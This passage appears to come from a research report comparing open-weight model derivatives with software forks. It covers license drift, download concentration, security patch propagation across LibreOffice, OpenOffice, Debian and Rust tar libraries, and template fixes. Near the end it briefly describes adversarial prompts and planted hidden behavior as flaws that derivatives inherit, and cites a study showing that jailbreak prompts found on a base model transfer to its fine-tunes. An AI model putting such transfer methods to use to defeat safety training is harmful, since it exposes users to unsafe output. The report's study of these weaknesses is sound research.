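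The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This fits a pattern in which many developers adopt a base model and later move on to others. The family trees don't show which models they move to, because publishers rarely record a link between two generations of base models. Even Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same release, count as the roots of separate families.

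### How derivatives differ from their parents

Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata within families of fine-tunes. They turned each record into a list of term frequencies, gave rarer terms more weight, and calculated how closely the lists matched. Members of a family resembled each other far more than random pairs did. Unexpectedly, models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

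Random changes would make a child model match its parent more often than its siblings. Suppose each child independently has a probability q of changing a certain tag, always to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − q, and two siblings match with probability (1 − q)² + q². If q is 0.1, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.82, so the parent is the closer match. If q is 0.8, they are 0.20 and 0.68, so the sibling is. Siblings match more often only when more than half of the children make the same change.

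Laufer and colleagues see the resemblance between siblings as evidence of pressure from the market or from developers' habits. But part of it may come from how tags and model cards are produced. Siblings carry a tag naming their shared base, and the base has no such tag, so siblings would look more alike if the comparison included it. Training software also writes similar tags and text for everyone who uses it. The text of siblings' model cards is similar too, but about 30 percent of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated."

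The clearest trend is in licenses. In 85 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had the same license. Where the license changed, it usually became less restrictive. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84 percent of the changes were from an earlier license to a later one. The first eight all restrict use in some way, including Google's Gemma license and several of Meta's Llama licenses. Common open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come later, but the last eight include one license that bars commercial use and another that forbids certain uses.

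Gemma's license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms, yet publishers of Gemma derivatives most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack those terms. Laufer and colleagues infer that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. But the same pattern would appear if publishers picked familiar licenses without reading the base model's terms.

Large base models usually list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English. A derivative's model card is also about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. Across the site as a whole, models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

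All of these findings concern how publishers describe their models. Laufer and colleagues compared metadata and model cards, but didn't run the models or examine their weights. A Qwen derivative that lists only English can probably still answer in Chinese, because editing the list of languages doesn't change the weights. Two siblings with nearly identical metadata could also respond very differently to a harmful request. The license and language trends therefore don't show whether safety training also drifts in one direction.

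### Millions of versions, few of them in wide use

The number of derivatives a model has is a poor measure of how many people use it. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was a classifier that detects explicit images.

Hugging Face's summer report on open models, published on August 14, 2026, shows that a small share of repositories receives nearly all downloads. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports the figures in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. There were 2.96 million public model repositories, and 85.6 percent of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5 percent, accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, gives the same numbers.

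*Economies of Open Intelligence* supports the general picture but doesn't match the exact percentages. The study covered downloads up to August 2025 and counted at most one per user per day. It found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, whereas the 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. Lifetime downloads can't fall, and publishers seem unlikely to have deleted half of these models, so the two sources probably count differently. Still, in the older data, the 2,875 models that had reached the weekly top 200, about one in every 650 on the site, made up 49.6 percent of all downloads.

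Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. The automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download an old Meta model called OPT-125M, but a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Automated downloads skew toward small models. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of lifetime downloads and those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent.

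The summer report's derivative counts seem sound. Constellation Research, another analyst firm, quotes 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's count is 4.7 times Llama's, which puts Llama at about 32,000. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, and at that rate would have passed 170,000 in early November. Hugging Face's fall report does put it above 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

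Alibaba claims a much higher figure of over 300,000 derivatives, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The company may be counting other sites, such as its own platform ModelScope, or using a looser definition. The Hugging Face count is better for comparing Qwen with Llama and Google because it comes from one site.

### The people in between

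Many users don't get a model from the company that trained it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other developers' models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. It publishes copies of other developers' models, converted so that people can run them on their own computers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had 9.6 percent, and Qwen's official account had 4.6 percent.

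Researchers must choose whether to credit a download of a converted Qwen model to Alibaba or to the converter, and the choice changes the rankings. The study sometimes credits such downloads to the base model's developer rather than the converter. Lambert and Brand exclude copies in two common conversion formats, GGUF and MLX, from their derivative counts because these copies would inflate the numbers for small, popular models.

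According to Constellation Research, the summer report ranks Unsloth third among sources of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth publishes compressed and fine-tuning-ready copies of models, many of them Qwen models, and sometimes repairs faults in them. People build on these copies, so Unsloth's changes can reach models whose publishers had no direct contact with Alibaba. Such intermediaries are more like Linux distributions, which package other people's programs for their own users, than like hard forks.

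### Base models compete with each other

A hard fork often competes with its upstream, as Valkey does with Redis, but most model derivatives don't compete with their base in this way. A compressed copy of Qwen lets people run Qwen on cheaper computers, and a medical fine-tune gives it a new use, so both tend to make Qwen more popular. Qwen competes mainly with other base models.

*Identifying Disruptive Models* tries to measure how often a derivative draws later developers away from its parent. For each derivative, it examines the models that appear in the following 90 days. X is the number built on the derivative alone, Z is the number built on its parent alone, and Y is the number built on both. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

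(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

It runs from −1, when everyone stays with the parent, to 1, when everyone moves to the derivative. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, it is 0.17.

The average score across 29,286 derivatives was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. These derivatives were relatively successful, since the study included only models that others had built on. Positive scores became more common once a derivative had about 149 direct children. Fine-tunes scored highest and adapters lowest, perhaps because adapters are awkward to build on.

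The index depends heavily on the parent's popularity. If 20 developers build on a fine-tune while 2,000 build on its famous parent, the fine-tune scores −0.98, even though 20 is a lot for a derivative. Scores fall further when developers list the original base instead of the model they actually used. The average therefore probably understates how much derivatives matter, but not by enough to suggest that they regularly replace their parents.

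The index also can't show one base replacing another, because there is no recorded link from Llama to Qwen, or even from Qwen2 to Qwen3. Lambert and Brand's data is better for this. They tracked monthly shares of new derivatives, counting only those with more than five downloads.

| | Earlier share of new derivatives | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta's Llama | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
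| All European models, mainly Mistral's | 58% (January 2024) | 4% |

Mistral's models led in derivatives first, then Llama's, then Qwen's. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead from June 2024, but that month's count includes the spam. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads a year later, in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

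Several things probably helped Qwen. Its models were good, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* points to its wide range of sizes and tasks and its frequent updates. Permissive licensing may also have helped. The technology site 钛媒体 reports in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* that over 80 percent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licenses that allow commercial use. These factors arrived together, so we can't tell from the data which mattered most.

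Switching to another base model is also much easier than building one. A developer who has fine-tuned Llama on a set of legal documents can fine-tune Qwen on the same documents. The developer has to train a new adapter but can reuse the dataset and most of the know-how, and the new training run costs far less than building a base. Developers of a software fork can rarely switch this way, because their work consists of changes to a specific codebase.

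American companies now build on Chinese bases too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 derived from Chinese models. The count includes fine-tuned models as well as models that were quantized, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original base of that size. Nvidia and AMD published the most new repositories in that period, over 200 each, and largely optimized them for their own hardware. The figure is therefore better evidence that US chipmakers need popular Chinese models to run well on their products than that American AI developers have given up on training their own bases.

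### When a base family slows down or closes

Llama is the best available example of a major model family whose releases slowed. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and few open models over the following year. Lambert and Brand found that Llama still accounted for about 10 percent of new derivatives, roughly the same as Google's Gemma. Llama's license lets people keep and modify copies they already have, so developers did not have to stop using it.

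The slowdown can't explain most of Llama's decline. Its share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, eight months before Llama 4 came out. Mistral and Google kept releasing models, but adoption of those models still stagnated. Developers seem to leave a base when a more attractive one appears, even if the old one is still getting updates.

Llama declined faster among people who use models through online services. On OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data covers only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Meta model made the top ten. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also warns that OpenRouter has a limited selection of models and an unrepresentative group of users. Still, the contrast with derivatives makes sense, because a customer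 of an online service can switch models by changing a setting, while someone with a working Llama pipeline has more to redo.

A full closure is harder to study because Lambert and Brand's data ends in March 2026, a month before Meta released its first closed model, Muse Spark, and Meta returned to open releases within months. Rai reported in mid-August that Meta and Nvidia had released new open models in recent weeks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major US lab, probably Meta, went back to open weights that summer. Meta's existing models had stayed in use. In its summer report, Hugging Face counted 227 million downloads of them in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's.

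Redis's contributors responded to its license change by continuing the project under another name. After Llama's slowdown, most new work went to other base models instead, probably because the Redis contributors had the full source code, while a true successor to Llama would have needed training data and hardware.

There are plenty of other base models to move to. 凤凰网 reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August. The Qwen model received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in popularity the site has recorded. American companies have also released large original models, including Nvidia's 561-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines Lab's 952-billion-parameter Inkling. But these models are open only in the narrow sense that their weights are public. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found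 that none came with the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. If one of these developers stops work on its model, outsiders will face the same obstacle as Llama's users.

### How the fork predictions fare

The fork studies recorded whether a fork or its original lasted longer. Model derivatives seldom replace their base, so this is usually the wrong comparison for models. The finding that hard forks slightly more often outlasted an active original is therefore weak evidence about how Qwen will fare against its own derivatives, and no evidence about how it will fare against the next base model.

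The prediction that most forks fade holds up well for models. Most attract few downloads, and about 95 percent of derivatives have no recorded children. Part of the reason is the same as for software, since copying a model is much easier than winning users for it. But unlike an abandoned fork, which gradually stops working with newer software and accumulates unrepaired flaws, an abandoned compressed model gives the same answers as on the day of its release, and its publisher may never have meant to update it. Counts of downloads and children don't record updates, so the claim that most derivatives never receive one is plausible but untested. It is also plausible but untested that a few popular derivatives will outlast their base's support, though Llama's continuing 10 percent share shows that people will keep building on a family that gets few new releases.

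Testing whether related models keep sharing improvements requires tracing particular fixes from one model to another. A family tree isn't enough, because a base-model tag records only where a derivative started, not what its publisher later took from the base. Two models would have the same tree whether they shared every later improvement or none.

Reunion is also rare among models. Merges make up only about 2 percent of the derivatives in the February 2026 network, and reunions are at most that share and probably far less, because most merges don't involve two teams joining forces. Software forks can grow so far apart that reconciling their code takes too much work, but this doesn't explain the low number for models well, since averaging two fine-tunes of one base takes little work however long ago their developers parted. A simpler explanation is that a developer who wants a better model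 can start from a newer base.

Little evidence supports or contradicts the prediction that a fork lasts when experienced maintainers join it or companies pay for the work. None of the lineage studies recorded who had worked on the base model, so they can't compare derivatives with and without people from the original team. Nvidia's Nemotron shows that a company with hardware to sell will pay for open models, but the largest Nemotron 3 models are original bases rather than derivatives. The closest test would be a well-funded derivative whose development continued after work on its base had stopped, but Llama's slowdown has not yet produced a clear example.

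## Who carries security fixes across software forks

Software projects keep better records than model publishers of how fixes pass between versions. A publicly reported security flaw usually has a number in the CVE list, a shared catalog of flaws, and projects that fix it tend to publish the date. Researchers can use these dates to measure patch propagation, the spread of a fix from the project that made it to related projects.

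### The seven steps of a fix

CVE-2024-12426 is a flaw in LibreOffice, a free office suite that split from OpenOffice in 2010. Opening a document that contained an attacker's link could make LibreOffice send the attacker private settings from the reader's computer. The fix went through seven steps, which are much the same for most open-source software.

1. Someone finds the flaw. Thomas Rinsma of Codean Labs found this one, according to LibreOffice's *CVE-2024-12426* (2025). AI is making this step faster. In LibreOffice's *Security Advisories*, the developers credit Anthropic's AI agents with finding several flaws that they announced in September 2026. The maintainers of Apache HTTP Server (2026), a widely used web server, reported an "extraordinary surge" in vulnerability reports that spring.
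2. The finder tells the maintainers in private, so that they can prepare a repair before attackers hear of the flaw. The Document Foundation, which runs LibreOffice, reserved the CVE number on December 10, 2024, four weeks before the public notice, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-12426* (2025). This step stalls when the finder can't work out whom to tell.
3. A developer writes the patch. Caolán McNamara of Collabora Productivity wrote this one, which stopped links inside documents from looking up settings. He also fixed at least three of the flaws that Anthropic's agents found, so faster discovery can pile work onto the same few people.
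4. The maintainers notify downstream projects. LibreOffice's maintainers published their advisory on January 7, 2025. Upstream maintainers rarely know about every fork, so a fork's developers generally have to watch for such notices themselves.
5. A developer ports the patch to each fork. It may apply unchanged if the fork's code is still the same. If somebody has moved or renamed the files, the developer has to find the right place for it, and if the surrounding code has changed, may have to rewrite it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model ported 42.3 percent of patches from the text editor Vim to its hard fork Neovim. Newer models can probably do better, but a maintainer still has to check and accept the result.
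6. The maintainers release a new version. LibreOffice 24.8.4 came out on December 19, 2024, so users had almost three weeks to install the repair before its developers described the flaw in public.
7. Users install the new version. They may not do so if the program doesn't tell them about it, or if the flawed code is buried inside another program.

### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

OpenOffice began in 2000, when Sun Microsystems published the code of an office suite it had bought. Oracle later acquired Sun and reduced its support for the project, so some OpenOffice developers founded the Document Foundation in September 2010 and started a fork called LibreOffice. Oracle handed OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation in June 2011. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?*, most of the developers had gone to LibreOffice, while OpenOffice kept the well-known name.

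LibreOffice and OpenOffice still share a lot of old code, including old flaws. Apache's developers fixed the settings flaw in OpenOffice 4.1.16, which Apache OpenOffice (2025) announced on November 10, 2025, 307 days after LibreOffice's advisory. Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64407* gives the flaw a new number but credits the same finder and cites LibreOffice's number. Marchiori (2025) publicly notified security specialists in *CVE-2025-64407* a day after the release.

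OpenOffice took far longer to fix another shared flaw. Both programs let a document display a second document in a frame, and both loaded the second one without asking the user. LibreOffice's developers announced their fix on May 24, 2023, according to the project's *CVE-2023-2255 Remote documents loaded without prompt via IFrame* (2023). Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64401* shows that a fix for this flaw also reached OpenOffice users only in version 4.1.16, 901 days later. Apache had released another version in December 2023 without the fix.

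Delays like these can leave users of the slower version worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because attackers can use the faster project's advisory to locate it. The harm in these two cases may have been small, since Apache rated both flaws as moderate and knew of no attacks that used them.

At the rate recorded from February to July 2025, people would have downloaded OpenOffice roughly 9 million times between LibreOffice's advisory on the settings flaw and Apache's repair. The project's reports to its parent organization, collected in the Apache Software Foundation's *OpenOffice* (2025), put total downloads at 385,284,081 on February 1 and 389,806,312 on July 1, an increase of about 4.5 million in 150 days, or 30,000 a day. Some of these must have been repeat downloads, so the number of people was smaller.

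OpenOffice's audience has shrunk, however. The Apache Software Foundation's *Media Alert* for version 4.1.10 reported up to 2.4 million downloads a month. Several years later, in 2025, the rate was about 900,000. The OpenOffice name seems to slow the loss of users but not stop it. LibreOffice's developers have complained that technology websites still recommend OpenOffice, which would help explain why new users keep choosing it.

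LibreOffice's developers have publicly advised people not to use OpenOffice, and accused Apache of disguising a lack of development with trivial edits to blank lines and HTML tags. Their criticism needs checking because they compete with OpenOffice for users. Heise's *Because of security vulnerabilities* supports part of it. A member of Apache's security team confirmed to Heise that OpenOffice had three unfixed flaws more than a year old, and Heise found that recent code changes mostly corrected typos and adjusted translations. Apache's own December 2024 report described the project's activity as low, though it listed 141 people with permission to change the code. None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive users, and Apache's spokesman said the project still had an active management committee.

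OpenOffice's developers have responded faster since then. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious Spreadsheets Can Run Code Without Macro Warnings in LibreOffice, OpenOffice* (2026) described a more dangerous flaw in both programs that let a spreadsheet run an attacker's code. LibreOffice's developers were again the first to fix it, and announced the fix on October 5, according to 窓の杜's *「LibreOffice」で6件の脆弱性修正、「Apache OpenOffice」共通の問題にも先んじて対処* (2026). OpenOffice 4.1.17, available by November 8, fixed this flaw and 12 others, according to OpenNET's *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода* (2026). OpenOffice's fix therefore came at most about five weeks after LibreOffice's announcement. The project is slow but not abandoned, and its developers issued another advisory on December 2, according to CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans OpenOffice* (2026), a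 French government notice.

Getting security fixes installed may have become harder. According to its release notes, Apache OpenOffice 4.1.16 removed an automatic update check that had made the program freeze on Macs. Without it, users have to learn about security releases some other way.

### How Linux distributions carry fixes

Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu often keep an older version of each program they package and add security fixes to it. Like forks, these downstream copies can miss a fix, but in distributions particular people have the job of carrying fixes across.

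The two LibreOffice flaws can be compared directly. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links each one to a notice from Debian's long-term-support team, which maintains older releases. The notice for *CVE-2024-12426* (OSV, 2025) is from January 2025, and the notice for the frame flaw, *CVE-2023-2255* (OSV, 2023), is from August 2023. The links give only the month, so the Debian delays below are ranges.

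| Flaw | LibreOffice's advisory | Debian long-term support | Apache OpenOffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames load without asking | May 24, 2023 | 69 to 99 days later | 901 days later |
| Links reveal settings | January 7, 2025 | At most 24 days later | 307 days later |

Two flaws in one program are too few to establish a typical delay for Debian or for distributions in general. Debian's team also had an easier task, because it was repairing an older copy of LibreOffice, while OpenOffice's code had been diverging from LibreOffice's for more than a decade. Even so, Debian and the volunteer OpenOffice project had the same public information on the same day, and Debian's users got the repair many months earlier.

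Distributions carry fixes in different ways. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-2255* (2023), its developers repaired the frame flaw in LibreOffice 6.4.7, but LibreOffice's own developers had fixed only versions 7.4 and 7.5, so someone had to adapt the patch to older code. FreeBSD volunteers instead packaged the whole of LibreOffice 24.8.4 (*editors/libreoffice*). This avoids adapting individual patches, but users have to accept everything else that changed in the new version.

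A package keeps its name when a distribution repairs it, so the system's normal updater can install the new copy. Users don't need to know that LibreOffice had a flaw or choose between rival versions. They can check the state of a repair on pages such as Debian's *CVE-2024-12426*, which list the affected package release by release.

This protection lasts only as long as the release is supported. Ubuntu's developers marked the frame flaw "ignored" for bionic, an older release, noting that it needed the fix but had passed the end of standard support. Anyone still running bionic without extended support kept the flawed program. The end date was public, though, while users of a fork often have no way to tell when its maintainer has stopped working on it.

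### TARmageddon and the missing maintainer

A flaw in a family of Rust libraries shows what can happen when a widely used fork has no such maintainer. The libraries unpack tar archives, which bundle many files into one. Each file in an archive can have its size recorded in two headers, one in the basic ustar format and one in the extended PAX format. When the PAX header gave the true size and the ustar header gave zero, the libraries used the zero. As a result, they did not skip past the file's contents and read the start of those contents as the next entry in the archive.

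An attacker could exploit this by hiding a second archive inside the first. A security scanner that read the sizes correctly would detect one harmless file, but a program using the flawed library would also unpack the hidden files. These could overwrite the program's settings and, in the worst case, let the attacker run code. The security company Edera, which used one of the libraries in its products, named the flaw TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518). It has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

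Each library was a fork of the one before. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes what happened to each, with dates.

| Library | Situation in 2025 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| async-tar | The original, with little maintenance | Maintainer acknowledged the report on September 2 and wrote a patch |
| tokio-tar | Abandoned, with over 5 million downloads | Someone replied on August 22 and received a patch, but published no repair |
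| krata-tokio-tar | Edera's own fork | Edera patched it, then retired it |
| astral-tokio-tar | Maintained by Astral, whose package manager uv uses it | Astral replied on August 22 and published a repair on October 21 |

Edera's staff found the flaw on August 21, 2025, had patches the next day, and gave everyone 60 days before making it public. Finding the people who could release the patches took much longer than writing them, because neither async-tar nor tokio-tar listed a security contact. Async-tar's design also differed too much from the forks' for it to use Edera's patch, so its maintainer had to write another.

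In an ordinary disclosure, the upstream developers fix the original and downstream users take the new version. Here, a fix to async-tar could not reach tokio-tar's users unless someone ported it to tokio-tar and released it. The reply from tokio-tar in Edera's timeline shows that somebody connected with the library had the patch two months before the public announcement, but no release followed, and Edera doesn't explain why.

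Edera's staff also wrote to the developers of several programs that used the libraries. Binstalk's developers planned to switch to Astral's fork or stop using the library, and the developers of opa-wasm found that they didn't use the dangerous function. The others had not answered when Edera published its account. Many more people probably never received a warning, because nobody has a full list of the programs involved. Alex Zenla, Edera's chief technology officer, explained in CyberScoop's *Researchers uncover remote code execution flaw in abandoned Rust code library* that the code is often an indirect dependency. A company may use a tool that uses a library that uses tokio-tar, and not know that it runs tokio-tar.

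Users of an abandoned library can have trouble moving to a maintained fork. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, points out that GitHub makes maintained forks hard to find among the many inactive ones. A fork's maintainer also may not be able to publish under the old package name, in which case the developers of every dependent program have to change the name in their settings. Until they do, they keep getting the old library. Edera retired its own fork partly to reduce confusion, leaving Astral's as the obvious choice.

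Many other packages could end up like tokio-tar. Zimmermann examined about 50,000 packages that at least two actively maintained projects with different owners relied on. A third belonged to organizations with at least two public members. Of the rest, a third had two or more people with the access needed to maintain them. So about 45 percent of all the packages seemed to depend on one person. Zimmermann thinks the method probably overestimates the number of maintainers, so the true share may be higher.

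### A count across 2,000 projects

These cases can't show how often fixes fail to cross between forks. The broadest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who searched 2,000 of the most popular software projects on GitHub for forks with at least 10 stars, at least 100 commits of their own, and a commit in the previous 12 months. They found 3,820 such forks across 977 of the projects.

Active forks are a tiny share of all forks. The reported figure is 0.08 percent, but this doesn't match the reported counts. The 3,820 active forks are 0.066 percent, or about one in 1,500, of the 5,801,648 forks first collected, and 0.13 percent of the 2,900,824 left after the removal of repositories that weren't software.

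Zhu and colleagues found that developers of the median active fork had offered 7.19 percent of its commits upstream in pull requests. Upstream maintainers merged about 90 percent of the pull requests they received, which suggests that a lot of useful work stays in forks only because nobody offers it.

That conclusion needs some caution because developers choose which changes to offer, and presumably pick those they expect upstream maintainers to want. Much of the rest may be new branding or features that make sense only in the fork. The researchers tested this by sending 73 pull requests with changes their software had identified as useful. At the time of writing, maintainers had merged three, and the rest were still under review or discussion. GitHub had also restricted the researchers' accounts for automated activity.

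Code quality is seldom the main obstacle, though. In a sample of 5,000 rejected pull requests, reviewers had technical concerns about only 17.3 percent. About a quarter duplicated work that upstream had already accepted, and another quarter broke the project's contribution rules, such as by including a long and messy series of edits. The duplicates are work wasted as a direct result of fragmentation, since two people solved the same problem without knowing about each other.

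Security fixes often need to move from upstream to the forks. Zhu and colleagues traced 33,767 commits from the day a developer wrote them in a fork, through their acceptance upstream, to their arrival in the last fork that took them. The median commit took 3.17 days, but a tenth took more than 50. Waiting for forks to pull in the change accounted for 72.9 percent of the total delay, far more than the time upstream maintainers spent on review. 414 forks had pulled changes more than 1,000 times and still had an average delay of over 10 days.

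The short median covers only changes that reached a fork. If ten forks need a fix, and five receive it within three days while the other five never do, the measured median would be three days or less even though half the forks remain exposed. The method also misses fixes copied by hand, so it can't measure the share of forks that never received a given fix.

The study's security check has similar limits. The researchers examined 153 cases in which a fork had a security-related change that another project in its family seemed to lack. They confirmed 83 as potential "one-day" vulnerabilities, flaws publicly known and fixed in one place but still open in another. They built working demonstrations for 35. Some involved known flaws in widely used components, such as the Dropbear login software, while others were milder, such as missing compiler protections.

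The 54 percent figure is the share of the search's results that were correct, not the share of forks that are vulnerable. The 153 cases came from a search that had already selected changes that looked useful, easy to port and absent from the other project. Because the search started with changes made in forks, the unprotected project was either upstream or another fork. For example, Marlin's developers took two years to make a repair that Ultimaker already had. The study has no comparable count of forks that lack upstream's security fixes.

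The study covers popular projects and active forks, which probably get more attention than most. An abandoned fork like tokio-tar would fail the activity test, so the study leaves out the worst cases. In the earlier GitHub count, 83 percent of hard forks had exchanged no code with an active original, which suggests that many fixes never pass between a fork and its original.

### What this predicts

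The evidence supports the prediction that fixes reach maintained forks late, but the delay varies widely. Most of the changes that Zhu and colleagues could trace arrived within days, while OpenOffice's users waited 307 days in one case and 901 in another. Delay should grow as a fork and its upstream project diverge, because porting takes more work, and shrink where someone is responsible for monitoring upstream, as at Debian. For models, this would mean that a repair to a base model reaches derivatives only when their publishers notice it and have a practical way to apply it.

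Abandoned forks will, almost by definition, never receive the fix, because no one is left to publish a release. The more useful prediction is that many users will stay anyway, as they did with tokio-tar, because they don't know that they depend on the fork or that a better-maintained version exists. People may likewise keep downloading an abandoned derivative model long after the developer of its base model has repaired a flaw that both share.

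A fork's popularity doesn't show that anyone maintains it. The most downloaded library in the TARmageddon family was the one that had no fix, and OpenOffice gained millions of downloads while its newest version had publicly known flaws. These are only two cases, but Zimmermann cites research in which packages with many users were much less likely to become inactive, so popularity lowers the risk of abandonment without ruling it out. Total downloads are an especially poor guide because they can't fall after the maintainers leave. Someone choosing a derivative on Hugging Face would learn more from whether its publisher has ever fixed a reported flaw, and how long that took.

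## Who repairs open-weight models, and whether repairs reach derivatives

An open-weight release contains both text files and weights. A developer can correct a settings file much as they would correct a program, but fixing a flaw in the weights usually takes more training. Every derivative made before the fix also has its own copy of the old weights.

| Flaw | Where it lies | Who can repair it | What a derivative's publisher has to do |
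|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a template, tokenizer or file conversion | Mostly text and settings files | The developer, or anyone who republishes the files | Copy the correction, and retrain if the error affected training |
| Weakness to adversarial prompts | Weights | The developer, through training; hosts, through filters | Retrain or add a filter |
| Hidden behavior planted upstream | Weights | The developer, by releasing clean weights | Rebuild from the clean base or train the behavior out |
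| Weak safety training | Weights | The developer, or anyone who can apply a patch | Retrain or apply a patch |

### Templates and tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into the numbered word-pieces a language model works with. A chat template arranges a conversation into the format used in the model's training, with special markers for things like the end of a turn. An error in either can make a good model give poor answers.

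Microsoft released Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, with errors. On January 10, 2025, Unsloth (2025) reported that the model's tokenizer used the wrong marker for the end of an answer, which left stray markers in the output. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the programmer Willison recognized the stray markers from earlier experiments with the model.

Another error affected people who fine-tuned Phi-4. Training programs fill out short examples with a padding marker, which they ignore when measuring the model's mistakes. Phi-4 used the same marker for padding and for the end of a text, so the programs could ignore the ending too, and the fine-tuned model might never learn to stop writing. Correcting the tokenizer file later would not change that model's weights, so anyone who had published such a derivative would have to train it again.

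Microsoft adopted Unsloth's corrections. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa, who posted for Microsoft on Hugging Face, proposed adding them to the official files. Microsoft's staff merged them after testing whether they made the model less capable, including whether its answers might stop too early. Unsloth reports that it had earlier worked with Google on Gemma and with Meta on Llama. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, by Unsloth's Daniel Han, describes similar faults, such as duplicated start markers in Llama 3.

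In the Phi-4 repair, an outsider found a bug, the original developer reviewed the fix, and everyone who downloaded the model afterwards benefited. Critics of the Linux comparison say open models lack this kind of contribution. The Phi-4 repair worked because tokenizer settings and templates are text that a reviewer can read line by line.

Phi-4's existing derivatives did not get the repair automatically. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user pointed the publisher of one derivative to Microsoft's corrected files and asked for the same changes. The publisher made them but had not yet checked that they worked. The derivative might have kept the fault if that user had not been following the base model.

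Even an active publisher can take days to update every copy. When Google revised the official chat template for its Gemma 4 models, Unsloth had to add it to each size separately. Records at Palo Alto Networks (2026), a security company, show that Unsloth updated the E4B size on July 17, 2026, the 31B size on July 18, and the 12B size on July 24. Bug reports are also split across sizes. In *fix*, a user called dimondev submitted the same one-line template correction for at least three sizes of Gemma 4.

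Some corrections stay outside the official release. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* is an unofficial replacement for the chat templates of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, and has reached version 22.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have several competing templates. Unsloth published corrections in August 2025. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* combines these with fixes from ggml-org, the group behind a popular program for running models. It also adds checks against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. In *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, another user proposed a fix for OpenAI's default template. This is fragmentation on a small scale, because someone who installs one version may miss a repair made in another.

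People outside the original developer's team also publish most converted copies. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Qwen's developers published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of their models to the GGUF format. They could therefore correct a template themselves in 0.2 percent of these files. The other publishers could replace the template without quantizing the weights again, but each would have to notice the correction.

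Correcting the file is not always enough either. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that a converted Gemma 4 file contained the right template, but Ollama, a program for running models locally, received a different one. The user saw the same problem with several large publishers.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* sensibly suggests that Google and Hugging Face maintain the official template, and that publishers of converted copies export their files again after each correction. Debian's security team does roughly the publishers' job for software, but publishers of converted copies have no comparable duty to their users.

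### Flaws that derivatives inherit through the weights

An adversarial prompt is a request with extra text that gets past a model's safety training. Anyone who downloads a base model can use its weights to search for such text, then try it on derivatives whose weights they can't inspect. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this on several base models and five fine-tunes of each. In every setting, prompts developed on a fine-tune's own base transferred to it better than prompts developed on an unrelated model. The base's internal values contained signs of which prompts would transfer, which suggests that the fine-tunes inherited the weakness.

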